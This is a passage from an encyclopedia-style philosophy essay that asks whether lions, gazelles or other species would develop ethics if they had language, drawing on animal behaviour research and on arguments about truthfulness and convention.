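# Would Other Language-Using Species Develop Ethics?

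## What is being asked when we imagine lions or gazelles with language?

Whether a non-human species would develop ethics if it had language is a question in moral philosophy that draws on evolutionary theory and the study of animal behaviour. In the thought experiment, lions or gazelles can talk as people do. They can report what happened yesterday, make promises, complain about each other and give reasons for what they did. Would they come to think of some acts as wrong? If so, would these be roughly the same acts that humans think are wrong? The version with lions and gazelles has no canonical source, but Darwin asked much the same thing about bees, and people ask it about intelligent life on other planets.

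The convergence thesis is the claim that minds with different origins would develop ethics or, in stronger versions, the same ethics. Its defenders base their arguments on what language, cooperation or reason requires of any mind. Their opponents think that ethics, or at least its content, comes from human biology.

One quick argument for the thesis goes back to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that morality binds rational beings as such and not humans in particular. *Morality and Rationality* sets out this line of thought and draws the consequence that animals fall outside morality only by circumstance: a nonhuman with language, and with the abstract reasoning that language makes possible, would be a moral agent. That may well be right, but it settles less than it seems to. A lion could act on moral judgments and judge that killing a rival's cubs is a duty.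 (Kant would deny this, because he thought that reason also fixes what morality requires, but that takes a further argument.)

### Lions, gazelles and bees

Lions, gazelles and honeybees live in very different ways, and the differences bear on what each would have to make rules about.

A lion pride consists of related females and their young, joined for a time by a coalition of males. Packer's *The African Lion* (2019) reviews some fifty years of research, much of it from the Serengeti in Tanzania. Females who give birth within a few months of each other raise their cubs together and nurse one another's young, and all the females in a pride breed at similar rates. Large male coalitions consist entirely of relatives, but pairs and trios sometimes include unrelated males, who support each other as fully as kin do.

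Serengeti prides do not usually hunt as a team. *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a study by the ecologist John Fryxell and colleagues, who used twelve years of radio-collar data on females to model how group behaviour affects hunting success. In their model, large prides last because they split into small hunting parties, whose members usually do not work together, and then regroup to share information, rear cubs and defend territory. Rearing cubs and defending territory are therefore probably more likely sources of lion ethics than dividing the proceeds of a joint hunt.

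Packer also describes lions as highly infanticidal. A male coalition holds a pride for about two years on average before rivals oust it or it moves on, and incoming males often kill the small cubs they find. A lioness whose cubs survive does not come into oestrus again until they are at least eighteen months old, but one who loses her cubs mates again within days or weeks. Killing small cubs therefore lets the new males father their own about eight months sooner on average. Philosophers find this the most useful fact about lions, and Sharon Street bases a well-known argument about evolution and value partly on it.

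Thomson's gazelles, which lions eat, live in much looser groups than lions do. According to Animal Diversity Web's *Eudorcas thomsonii*, they form groups of 5 to 60 that split and join readily, with no apparent permanent membership or hierarchy. Males defend small territories in the breeding season. A mother hides her newborn calf in long grass and returns a few times a day to nurse it, and about half of all calves die in their first year. A gazelle with language would have plenty to talk about, but it might seldom talk to the same neighbour for long.

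A honeybee colony is closer-knit than either. According to *Methods to estimate breeding values in honey bees*, it contains one queen, around ten thousand workers and several hundred males, called drones. The workers are female and almost all sterile. When one does lay an egg, other workers remove it 99% of the time, according to *Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load in Hemolymph*. *Self Assessment in Insects* describes how the first young queen to emerge kills her rivals in their cells, and how queens that emerge together typically fight until only one is alive. Darwin used the hive as his example of a society whose sense of duty would shock a human one.

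### Four claims of rising strength

"Talking lions would have ethics" can mean at least four things:

1. They would have social norms, that is, rules of conduct that a group upholds.
2. They would have moral concepts, such as *wrong* or *owed*, and would use them to judge conduct by a standard that does not reduce to the speaker's own interest.
3. They would share our basic moral principles.
4. They would extend those principles to other species.

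Each can be true while the next is false, as the behavior of lions at a carcass shows. Packer reports an "ownership rule" among feeding lions. Larger classes of lion generally push smaller ones aside, but lions of the same class, such as adult females, do not displace one another from their feeding places. However, *Wild Ungulate Prey Size and Feeding Group Demographic Structure Affect Interactions*, which draws on monitoring of lions in the Maasai Steppe from 2004 to 2023, found that adult females do compete with one another at kills. Researchers disagree about whether animals must understand such a regularity as a rule before it counts as a norm. Lions with language could avoid that difficulty by stating the rule.

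Suppose lionesses tell their daughters not to push into another's place, and drive off any who don't listen. They have a social norm. But suppose the only reason any of them can give for it is that a lioness who pushes in gets bitten. Then they have no moral concept, because a lioness who could push in without being bitten would see no reason not to.

In a different case, a third lioness, who has eaten and has nothing to gain, watches a strong sister shove a weak one off the carcass and says that the strong one did wrong. She would say the same if she had done the shoving herself. This is a moral judgment by the definition above, but her other moral judgments may differ greatly from ours. She may believe, equally without self-interest, that cubs have no claim to meat until the adults have finished, and that incoming males are right to kill the young of the males they replace.

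The lions might instead hold more familiar principles, such as not killing those who have done no harm, not taking what another holds, and looking after the young. But they might apply these principles only to their own species, or only to their pride. They would then argue carefully about how to divide a zebra, and it would not occur to any of them that they had wronged the zebra by killing it. Only lions who thought they had wronged it would satisfy the fourth claim.

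The third claim is plausible only if "our" principles are a short list of very general ones that most human societies accept in some form, since humans disagree with each other about a great deal. The fourth claim is more demanding still because it concerns the scope of morality, meaning which beings a principle protects, and humans themselves extend their principles to other animals inconsistently at best.

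The claims about norms and concepts concern convergence of form, in which different species come to have moral concepts and rules, whatever the rules are. The claims about principles and scope concern convergence of content, in which different species come to accept the same principles. Some people, such as Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce, accept convergence of form but doubt convergence of content. They argue that many social mammals already have a morality, but Fitzpatrick reports in *Animal Morality* that they consider its content "species-relative", so that chimpanzee norms are probably quite different from those of wolves or humans.

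Convergence on reflection can hold even where convergence of content fails, because species that start with different principles might still agree after full information and careful reasoning. If lions permit the killing of small cubs because they believe the cubs feel nothing, better information might end the permission. If they already know what the cubs feel but do not see why it matters, agreement would depend on whether reasoning could change their minds. Reflection can also end an existing agreement. Lions who condemn killing cubs only because it weakens the pride would drop the rule if they learned that it does not, while humans who condemn it for the cub's sake would keep theirs.

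### Having a morality and being right

"Would lions be moral?" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a group's morality is the code of conduct or the values that its members endorse or practise, whether or not these are justified. In the normative sense, morality is the correct or most justified system of values. Fitzpatrick gives the example of a neo-Nazi, who has a morality in the descriptive sense because he holds beliefs and attitudes about moral issues, but lacks one in the normative sense if those beliefs are false or irrational.

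Lions who sincerely approved of killing cubs would be in the same position. We could say without contradiction that they have a morality and that it is terrible. The four claims are descriptive predictions about what talking lions would think, so finding them ugly is not a reason to doubt them. Kind behavior is not by itself evidence of a morality. Lionesses already nurse each other's cubs, but this doesn't show that they think they ought to.

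The descriptive question can also become a dispute about definitions. Fitzpatrick argues that people who dispute whether animals have morality disagree mostly about how to define it and rather little about the data. The same could easily happen with imaginary lions. A philosopher who thinks that a moral judge must be able to step back and examine her own motives will want more from the fed lioness than a disinterested verdict, but need not predict anything different about what the lioness would say or do. So it helps to define "moral concept" in advance, as in the second claim, and to treat whether lions have any more demanding capacity as a separate question.

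### Two ways to give a lion language

The answer to the thought experiment can depend on which kind of lion we imagine. It could be a present-day lion given language, with its appetites, attachments and way of life unchanged. Or it could come from a lineage of big cats that evolved language over a long period, along with whatever social life language requires.

It isn't clear that a lion with language simply added is a coherent creature. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Dennett suggests in *Kinds of Minds* that we might understand the lion perfectly well, with the usual effort of translation, but learn next to nothing about ordinary lions, because a mind with language would be so unlike theirs. Adding language might even give the lion a mind for the first time, though he does not insist on this. Dennett is writing about minds rather than ethics,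 but if he is right, a lion could hardly gain language and remain otherwise unchanged.

A short parable posted online, *if a lioness could speak*, makes a similar point. A talking lioness with a thorn in her paw says that she had better remove it, because it hurts her. A man objects that a lion would have no concept of itself, so she stops referring to herself. He objects that "better" reflects a human way of seeing the world, so she speaks only of desire. She then gives up her categories and her grasp of past and future. Finally he asks how a lion could have language at all, and she can only roar. This is only a story, but anyone who imagines a lion that gains language and is otherwise unchanged must decide which of these concepts she keeps. Whether she can think of one thing as "better" than another is already a large part of the dispute over whether she would have ethics.

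An evolved lineage poses the opposite difficulty, because too much may change. Children take years to learn to talk, and they learn from adults who tolerate them. Speech is also of limited use to animals that cannot rely on what others tell them. A reasonable conjecture, then, is that a talking species needs long childhoods and a fair amount of trust. If so, cats whose young faced new killers every couple of years might never have developed language without first changing how they lived. The descendants of gazelles might have needed steadier company than a herd that forms and dissolves. By the time either lineage could talk, it might resemble humans in many of the ways that matter to ethics.

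Convergence therefore looks more likely for the evolved lineage, but it would also be weaker evidence of what language or reason does on its own. If lions had to acquire something like a human social life before they could speak, that social life might explain their agreement with us. The lion with language added is a better test of what language alone can do, provided that the case makes sense. Much of the argument about biology depends on which case is meant. An opponent of convergence holds the lion's motives fixed and asks what moral code they would produce. A defender can fairly reply that no species with those motives would have developed language, and the opponent can then ask what evidence supports that claim.

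### Moral truth and agreement between species

Moral realism is the view that some moral truths hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. A realist who thinks it is wrong to kill cubs for reproductive advantage would say it remains wrong even if every lion and every human approved. Antirealism is the view that no moral truths are independent of attitudes in this way. Some antirealists think moral judgments express attitudes, while others think they are true only relative to a standpoint.

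It may seem that realists must expect talking lions to share our moral judgments and that antirealists must expect them not to. Greenberg (2011), answering a reader's question about intelligent species on the website AskPhilosophers, comes close to this claim about realists. He says that if moral judgments reflect universal standards that bind all rational beings, then any rational species that evolved would have to share the moral judgments of the others.

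Greenberg's inference from realism to agreement is too quick, because a standard can bind a species that has never noticed it. The facts about infection were the same during the centuries when physicians blamed bad air, but clever people missed them. Lions might likewise reason well about most things but have a blind spot about other males' cubs, because natural selection never favoured those who saw the matter clearly. The inference needs a further premise, that minds of any origin can find the moral truth and generally do. Kant had something like the first half of that premise, since on a Kantian view the standard lies in reasoning itself. Greenberg's inference therefore works better for Kant than for realism in general, though even on Kant's view a being who can reason may reason badly.

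If moral judgments instead reflect norms internal to a culture, Greenberg claims only that they "might well vary" with the species, and imagines a culture in which it is always wrong to show pain. But the judgments might also coincide. Suppose explorers found ten talking species that all condemned killing companions and breaking promises. Shared needs could explain this without appeal to moral truth, because animals that depend on each other do badly when they cannot trust each other. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because water resists both in the same way, which doesn't show that there is a correct shape for an animal to have.

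Agreement could still be evidence for moral realism, especially if shared needs did not predict it. For example, lions might conclude that a zebra's pain matters, even though this goes against all their interests. An antirealist might attribute even that agreement to a habit of generalising that language-using minds share. Disagreement that persisted despite full information and careful reasoning would be awkward for a realist who thinks that reason leads every mind to the moral truth. A realist who thinks that some minds cannot reach that truth could accept the disagreement more easily, but would need to explain why human minds are not among them.

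## What do social animals already have, and what would language add?

A species that acquired language would keep the feelings and habits it already had. If lions already felt concern for others, or anger at bad treatment, then to develop ethics they might need little more than words for these feelings. Researchers have looked for both feelings in animals that are easier to test than lions, and the results are more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

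### Rats that open a door

Much of the discussion of concern for others centers on an experiment by Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015), reported in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*. They put one rat in a shallow pool and its cagemate on dry ground beside it, behind a transparent partition with a round door that the dry rat could roll open. Each pair had one five-minute session a day for twelve days. Nine of the ten dry rats learned to open the door, and they got faster with practice. They were much slower when the pool held no rat or when a stuffed toy replaced the cagemate. In a separate test with eight new pairs and no water, only one rat opened the door. A desire for company alone doesn't seem to explain why the rats opened the door, because a dry cagemate would provide just as much company.

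Sato and colleagues then swapped the roles, and the rats that had been in the water learned to free their cagemates sooner than the original helpers had. This would make sense if rats that have been soaked feel more for another rat in the water. But these rats had also spent up to twelve days watching a cagemate work the door, and Sato and colleagues accept that the rats may have learned something by watching.

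In the last experiment, rats chose between a door to a soaked cagemate and a door to chocolate cereal. Their choice depended partly on their training. Rats that had learned to open doors by freeing a cagemate went to the cagemate first in 78% of trials. Rats that had learned with cereal as the reward did so in 48%, which is no better than chance. Sato and colleagues argue that if training alone decided the choice, the second group would have gone to the cagemate first in only about 22% of trials, the rate at which the first group went for the cereal. That argument is reasonable, but none of the rats was short of food, and well-fed rats apparently value freeing a wet cagemate about as much as a snack.

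It is less clear whether empathy explains this behaviour. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues (2017) also found that rats would rather release a wet rat than a dry one, but their further experiments traced the preference to contact with the released rat and to the attraction of being near a pool. The pool explanation is a little odd, since Sato's rats kept out of the water when they had the choice. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants that also discusses rats, describes an experiment in which rats freed another rat even though it went into a separate chamber where they could not meet it. However, the same review describes rats that had learned to free cagemates from a restraining tube and went on opening the tubes when they were empty. When experimenters tried Sato's task with Wistar rats, none of them opened the door.

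Some rats, in some conditions, probably respond to another rat's distress, but nobody has shown that they do it for the other rat's sake rather than to end something unpleasant for themselves. The philosopher Mark Rowlands would say that even this can amount to acting morally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, if an animal's distress reliably tracks the distress of others and reliably moves it to help, then the badness of the other's situation is its reason for acting, whether or not the animal thinks of it that way. Rowlands calls such an animal a moral subject, meaning that it acts on moral reasons but does not deserve praise or blame.

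Rowlands may be right, but the convergence thesis needs a concept of obligation. Suppose the rats could talk, and one on dry ground said, "Get him out, he's soaked." That would be kind, but it would not yet involve the idea that another rat, who felt nothing, ought to have opened the door too.

### Cucumber and grapes

A sense of fairness would be closer to what the thesis requires, because people who complain of unfairness usually appeal to a standard. Brosnan and de Waal (2003, *Monkeys reject unequal pay*) trained brown capuchin monkeys to trade a small stone to an experimenter for food. The main results come from five females. When a monkey and her neighbour both got cucumber, she almost always traded. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, she often kept the stone, threw it out, or refused the cucumber. Refusals were even more frequent when the neighbour got the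 grape for doing nothing. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that aversion to inequity has an early evolutionary origin.

*Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008) reports an objection by the psychologist Clive Wynne, based on one of Brosnan and de Waal's own control conditions. The monkeys refused on 43% of trials when a neighbour got the grape, but on 49% when the experimenter put the grape in an empty space where the neighbour normally sat. Since the control had no neighbour to resent, the monkeys may simply not have wanted cucumber with a grape in view. Brosnan and de Waal's partial answer was that refusals rose during a session when there was a neighbour and fell when there wasn't. With five monkeys, though, that difference could not reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

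Fletcher also reports the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's point that a capuchin who refuses her cucumber makes the inequality worse, because she goes without while her neighbour keeps eating grapes. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing an unfair offer there makes the two players equal.

Fletcher tried a design that avoids these problems. Seven male capuchins each chose between two drawers. Both drawers gave the chooser one piece of food, but one gave a partner one piece and the other gave the partner three. The males picked the equal drawer more often than chance when a partner was present, and at chance when the partner's place was empty. Only one of the seven showed a significant preference individually. The preference for the equal drawer could also be described as grudging, because it kept two extra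 pieces from the partner at no gain to the chooser.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to settle whether animals dislike inequity. The researchers pooled the raw data from 23 experiments in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward, for a total of 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. They compared two hypotheses. If animals dislike inequity, they should refuse more often when a partner does better. If they are merely disappointed, they should refuse more often whenever better food is in view, whoever gets it.

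In Ritov and colleagues' analysis, a better-treated partner raised the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.3 (converted from their coefficients, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1 to 1.7), which was not statistically significant. Having better food in view raised the odds by a factor of about 1.7, which was significant. The most informative comparison used only trials where better food was in view. In those trials, whether a partner received the better food made no difference on average (a factor of 1.0, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.4). The intervals are wide enough that there could still be a modest effect. Ritov and colleagues add that a single species might differ from the rest, and that they had to leave out other kinds of test, including the dog experiments that have often reported a dislike of inequity.

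Bonobos may be averse to inequity. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo and combined the results with older data, for a total of nine animals. The odds that a bonobo would trade were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better. The researchers then repeated a test that had counted against inequity aversion in chimpanzees. In that test, chimpanzees refused the worse food more often when a human gave it to them than when a machine did, and it made no difference whether another chimpanzee was there to get the better food, so they seemed disappointed in the human.

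The bonobos, by contrast, refused most when a machine gave better food to a partner, which fits a dislike of inequity. But that dislike should also have made them refuse when a human did the same, and they didn't. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation. Only three bonobos faced the machine, so it would be unwise to rely much on the result until somebody repeats the experiment.

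The evidence for a sense of fairness in animals is therefore weak. But under the rival explanation, a chimpanzee is upset because the person could have treated it better, which means it has an expectation about how others will behave towards it. That is arguably closer to a grievance than comparing its food with another animal's would be. Almost all of this work counts only refusals by the animal with the worse deal, so it leaves open whether an animal would mind if another were treated worse.

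### When is a habit a norm?

Animals might have norms without having a sense of fairness. A shared habit is not enough to make a norm, because everyone runs for shelter in the rain and there is no norm about it. Researchers disagree about what else a norm requires.

On the philosopher Kristin Andrews's account of "naïve normativity", an animal needs only to recognise other agents, tell its own group from outsiders, learn the group's ways from others, and be sensitive to whether behaviour fits those ways. This sensitivity can be a feeling, such as discomfort at seeing a breach, and the animal need not represent any rule. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra 2024), which Andrews co-wrote, defines social norms by the community's behaviour rather than the animal's psychology. On this definition, a social norm is a pattern of conformity that community members maintain by rewarding those who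 conform or penalising those who don't. In *The week of animal social norms!*, Andrews sums up a companion paper by saying that animals have the right kinds of minds for social norms.

One example comes from a zoo where the female chimpanzees had started walking with their arms crossed, which is inefficient. Two new females joined the group, and only one adopted the walk. She later seemed better integrated than the other. If the walk helped her gain acceptance, the group was maintaining it in the required sense. But two chimpanzees are too few to establish that it helped, since she might have been more sociable, which would explain both the copying and the acceptance.

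A standard worry about this definition is that it is too broad. When Mormon crickets swarm, they march together and eat the crickets that don't march. This is a pattern of conformity that members of a group enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Westra, Andrews and their colleagues accept that the definition includes such cases. They think that some norms rest on very simple dispositions and others, such as human norms of language use, on much richer ones.

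Powell (2023), in *Social norms and superorganisms*, defines norms by their function, which is to settle conflicts in the group's favour when individuals in a closely cooperating group could gain at its expense. Powell thinks this takes policing, meaning enforcement by the many against the one, and that the enforcement has to be impartial. If animals act only when they or their kin are the victims, Powell would call it self-interest. The male cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, chases his female partner when she drives a client away by biting it. This doesn't count, because he has lost a client too. Mere traditions don't count either, so Powell would exclude the cross-armed walk unless the other chimpanzees punished those who walked normally.

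Lions do badly by this standard. Those that hang back and let others take the risks suffer no retaliation from their companions, even though, as Powell notes, lions' cooperative way of life seems well suited to the evolution of norms.

Powell's best non-human case is the social insects. In some species, workers destroy eggs that other workers lay, control what larvae eat so that they become workers instead of surplus queens, and kill any surplus queens that emerge. In some ant colonies without a queen, an ant that displays a higher rank than she holds may be sprayed with a secretion that marks her as an offender, and low-ranking nestmates then attack her. Powell grants that the insects probably have no conception of the norms they follow.

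These definitions lead to quite different conclusions about convergence. If Westra and Andrews are right, many animals without language already have social norms, and it would be surprising if talking lions had none. But on their definition even crickets have norms, so we learn little from the claim that lions would too. On Powell's definition, the convergence is more striking, because humans and insects developed the same kind of institution independently, but it is also less general. Lions have cooperated for a very long time without policing one another, so language would give them norms only if it led them to start policing.

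Language might well help social animals enforce rules together. Powell draws on the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's proposal that early humans used language to conspire against violent bullies and kill them. A strong lioness can beat any one of her weaker sisters, so each has reason not to attack first. If they can agree beforehand to attack together, the risk to each is much smaller. But they could do the same to a lioness who had done nothing wrong. Group enforcement makes a rule effective even if none of the enforcers think the rule is right.

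### Why Korsgaard and de Waal stop short

The contemporary Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks the essence of morality is forming judgments about what we ought to do and acting on them. This requires what she calls normative self-government, the ability to stand back from a motive and consider whether to act on it. A rat that frees its cagemate may have an admirable motive, but it has presumably never asked itself whether it should have that motive. Korsgaard therefore holds that morality marks a real break between humans and other animals.

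The primatologist Frans de Waal did as much as anyone to argue that apes have sympathy. He described, for example, how bystander chimpanzees hug and groom the loser of a fight. But he too was "reluctant to call a chimpanzee a 'moral being'", because he thought there was little evidence that animals "judge the appropriateness of actions that do not directly affect themselves". This reason differs from Korsgaard's, since a creature could make such disinterested judgments without ever examining its own motives. The fed lioness who objected to the shoving at the carcass would pass de Waal's test but might fail Korsgaard's.

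Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues found a little evidence against de Waal. Captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or of a group hunting monkeys, although no infant they knew was in danger. The researchers suggested that chimpanzees might have a norm against harming infants, but the chimpanzees may also have looked longer because the killing was rare or alarming.

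Critics of Korsgaard say her standard is too high, since young children and many adults seldom examine their motives and we still credit them with some moral understanding. Rowlands adds that it isn't obvious how examining a motive gives anyone control over it, because the examination is one more mental event and we can ask what controls it. This is a good objection to the idea that reflection explains self-control, but a weaker one to the idea that someone who never asks what she should do lacks an important part of ethics.

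The convergence thesis depends largely on whether language would bring each missing capacity. If language brings reflection, Korsgaard should expect talking lions to be moral agents almost at once. But if de Waal is right that morality is built from feelings, talking lions would still build theirs from lion feelings, and even a perfectly impartial lioness might be unmoved by things that horrify us.

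### What speech would add

The philosopher Mary Midgley suggested that the sympathies of animals might be the raw material of moral life, which intelligence and "especially speech" would still have to organise. A killing among wild chimpanzees helps show what that organising would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the story from the ecologist Carl Safina. Duane, a former alpha male, used to lead females away from the group to dominate them for sex. When one female, Lola, misunderstood him and did not follow, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries.

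If the other chimpanzees could talk, they could state a general rule. A female who saw the attack might already fear Duane from then on, and perhaps large males in a rage. With language, she could say that no male may beat a female for refusing to follow him, including her own son and males not yet born. Animals without language can also respond to general categories. Powell cites evidence that insects can learn the concepts of sameness and difference and transfer them from one sense to another. So an animal might have something like a rule in its head without words, but it can't easily find out whether its neighbour has the same rule, or negotiate an exception for a male whom the female attacked first.

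The chimpanzees could also talk about those who weren't present. Duane's strategy worked partly because he took females where nobody could see. One who had been through it could keep away from him herself, but she had no way to warn Lola. Animals can learn about each other by watching, so reputation does not strictly require speech. Speech lets it spread beyond the witnesses. It would also give the chimpanzees constant practice at discussing conduct in which they had no stake, and that is roughly the thing de Waal thought was missing. (They would get practice at slander too.)

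With language, the other chimpanzees could ask Duane why he did it. Without it, they can scream at him, avoid him or try to appease him, but they can't ask for an explanation. Duane might answer that Lola wouldn't come when he wanted her to, and the others could accept or reject that as a justification. If they accepted it, the next male could appeal to it too. Exchanging reasons seems to be the hardest addition to get without language, because a reason has to be a claim that something is the case, and it is hard to see how a scream could convey that.

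Finally, Duane could ask himself the question. Monkeys and dolphins already seem able to track how uncertain they are, but an animal that knows it is unsure of an answer is still far from wondering whether anger is a good enough reason to hurt someone. One plausible conjecture is that speakers learn to question their own motives by first having to answer to others. If so, self-examination depends on company as well as language, and talking gazelles, whose neighbours constantly change, might do less of it than talking lions.

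None of this would make the chimpanzees care about Lola. They could state a rule, spread the news, hear Duane's reasons, reflect carefully, and still conclude that a female who won't follow a male has only herself to blame. Language would let a species turn its reactions into principles, but it wouldn't supply the reactions. It therefore supports convergence of form much better than convergence of content.

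### Apes with keyboards

Researchers have tried something like the thought experiment on a small scale. From the 1970s, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues raised several apes among humans who communicated with them by speech and by pointing to lexigrams, printed symbols that stand for words. The best known was Kanzi, a bonobo. In tests published in 1993, he responded correctly to roughly 70% of 660 spoken requests, many of them deliberately odd, and did slightly better than a two-year-old child. His own messages were short, and most were requests.

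The lexigrams included symbols for "good" and "bad". Lyn, Franks and Savage-Rumbaugh (2008) studied how Kanzi, another bonobo called Panbanisha and a chimpanzee called Panpanzee used these symbols, and saw precursors of morality in that use. "Precursors" seems the right word, because the apes had learned the symbols from caregivers who used them to approve and disapprove, and an ape could easily take "bad" to mean *the sort of thing that gets me into trouble*. Such an ape would be like the lioness whose only reason not to push in is that she would get bitten.

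An ape would provide better evidence if it called something one ape did to another "bad" when no human had ever scolded it for that behavior and it had nothing to gain by saying so. The evidence would be strongest if the ape also called its own conduct "bad" when nobody had noticed it. This would show that an ape can acquire a moral concept. It still would not show convergence in the full sense, because the apes got their evaluative words from us, and the convergence thesis says that a species with its own language would come up with a moral concept.

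In a 2019 paper on non-human personhood, the philosopher and economist Don Ross similarly suggests that elephants are not now persons in the sense that humans are, but could become persons. He argues, roughly, that human selves depend on public language, because people learn to give an account of themselves over time and others hold them to it. Elephants have long lives, good memories and lasting relationships, so the main thing they lack may be a suitable medium of communication.

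Elephants look like promising candidates. The philosopher Birte Wrage and colleagues argue that African elephants already form moral communities by the standards of ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that stresses how people depend on one another. They point to cooperative care of the young and vulnerable, and to elders who lead without coercion. But this describes how elephants live, not what they think about it. If Ross is right, elephants would be a much better test than lions with language simply added, because less about them would have to change. They would also be a less demanding test, because agreement from an animal that already looks after its weaker companions and respects its elders would tell us little about whether language could persuade an animal that kills cubs.

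### How close do living species come to language?

Wild bonobos come closer to language than most researchers expected. In *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) analysed about 700 recordings and noted more than 300 features of the situation in which each call occurred. They used these features to estimate what the calls mean and whether the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts. They found four types of combination whose meaning does depend on the parts. In three of them, one call seems to modify the other, much as "toy" modifies "lion" in "toy lion", which doesn't mean a real lion.

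Combining meanings matters for ethics because general rules require it. A speaker who can only call out "male" and "danger" cannot say *which* males are dangerous, or when. But the combinations Berthet and colleagues describe are pairs of calls about what the caller is doing or what is happening nearby. A rule about how males should treat females would need much more structure, and a way to refer to what is absent or merely possible.

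With sperm whales, by contrast, researchers know a lot about the structure of the sounds and very little about what they mean. The whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly nine thousand codas from the Caribbean and found that they vary in rhythm, tempo and finer adjustments of timing that whales match to one another during an exchange. Beguš and colleagues (2025) reported that codas also differ in acoustic quality, in a way that resembles the difference between human vowels. A system like this could carry a great many distinct messages, but its structure alone doesn't show that it does, because birdsong and human music are also built from a small stock of parts and neither is used to state facts.

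Sperm whales would be an excellent test if they turn out to have something like language, because their ancestors parted from ours long before apes existed and no human has taught them a vocabulary. They live in lasting family groups, and some biologists have suggested that they moderate their sonar when diving close together to avoid hurting each other's hearing. If so, that could be a norm or just a habit that each whale finds convenient. It would help to know how the others respond when one whale is careless, and whether any of them later tells a whale who wasn't there about it.

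## Does using a language already commit its speakers to moral norms?

Some philosophers think that no community could have a language unless its members already followed certain norms, above all a norm of truthfulness. If they are right, talking lions would have at least a little ethics simply because they talk. This would help the convergence thesis, because the result would hold whatever lions feel.

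Arguments of this kind may show that speakers usually tell the truth without showing that anyone thinks they ought to. Or they may show that speakers ought to be honest with each other but still leave them free to lie to outsiders or kill them.

### A pride of liars

Peter Winch, a British philosopher in the tradition of Wittgenstein, made one of the boldest arguments in a 1960 essay called "Nature and Convention". He was replying to Karl Popper, who had claimed that justice is conventional in all its branches because norms of conduct are akin to decisions. As Hertzberg explains in *Peter Winch*, Winch answered that some parts of morality can't be conventional, because every convention presupposes them. His example was telling the truth. The argument goes roughly like this:

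1. A group can have conventions only if its members can communicate.
2. They can communicate only if speakers normally say what they take to be true.
3. So truth-telling can't be a convention that they adopted, because they would have needed it already in order to adopt anything.
4. So every society with a language has a norm of truthfulness.

The second premise looks strong when we try to imagine the opposite. Suppose a pride agrees that every lioness will say the reverse of what she believes. One of them sees zebra at the river and tells the others, "There are no zebra at the river," so they set off to hunt there. Before long that sentence means that there *are* zebra at the river, and the pride is telling the truth again in a slightly different language. If the lionesses instead said true and false things at random, their listeners would learn nothing and would presumably stop listening.

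So lying can't be the general practice. But "norm" in the conclusion can mean either what speakers normally do or what they ought to do, and the argument supports only the first. The lionesses might tell the truth because they seldom have reason to lie, or because the others bite liars. The philosopher R. F. Holland made a related objection, that Winch's reasoning could not account for the inward demand for truth that leads some people to risk everything for it. According to Hertzberg, Winch admitted that he had not shown truthfulness to be a moral virtue in every possible human society. He still held that what an individual can find significant is connected with the institutions of her society. That seems right, since a lioness could hardly risk her life for the truth in a society with no practice of telling it, but the practice can exist without any lioness having the virtue.

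In an older argument, Thomas Aquinas and Kant both held that lying is wrong because it turns speech against its own purpose, which is to communicate what the speaker thinks. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams accepts that assertions are in some sense meant to be true but denies that anything follows about what a speaker should do. A speaker who wonders whether to lie already knows that her listeners expect the truth, which is why a lie would work. Williams argues that the nature of assertion could rule out lying only by making it impossible, and lying is obviously possible.

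### Truthfulness as a convention

The American philosopher David Lewis said that truthfulness *is* a convention, which seems to flatly contradict Winch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*, Lewis treats a language as a function from sentences to meanings, an abstract object that exists whether or not anyone speaks it. A community speaks the language when its members adopt a convention of using it. A convention in his sense solves a coordination problem, where everyone benefits from doing the same thing but another choice would have worked as well, as with driving on the left.

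The convention that matters for language is one of truthfulness and trust. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes Lewis as saying that to be truthful in a language is to try never to utter sentences that are not true in it. Trust is the corresponding habit of believing what others say.

Lewis and Winch disagree less than they seem to. For Lewis, the alternative to being truthful in our language is being truthful in a different one, not general lying. The lions' convention determines which sounds go with which facts. They could have used different sounds for zebra and river, but they would still have needed some such arrangement.

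Lewis considered the objection that truthfulness is more like a social contract than a convention, because a decent person tells the truth out of obligation, even against her own interest. He agreed that among decent people it is a social contract, but saw "no reason why it cannot be a social contract and a convention as well", in a passage that UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014) sets for discussion. Lewis counted a sense of obligation among the interests that can keep a convention going. His theory therefore has room for a duty of honesty but doesn't produce one, because it takes people's decency as given. Purely selfish lionesses could also satisfy his definition of a convention, provided that each of them usually did better by telling the truth.

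Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, tries to derive a duty by adding a principle of fair play. The argument has four steps:

1. The convention of truthfulness helps to fix what the sentences of a language mean.
2. Everyone who speaks the language benefits because other speakers mostly keep to the convention, sometimes at a cost to themselves.
3. Anyone who benefits in this way from a just, cooperative practice ought to keep its rules too.
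4. So a liar treats the other speakers of her language unfairly, even if her lie does the language no harm.

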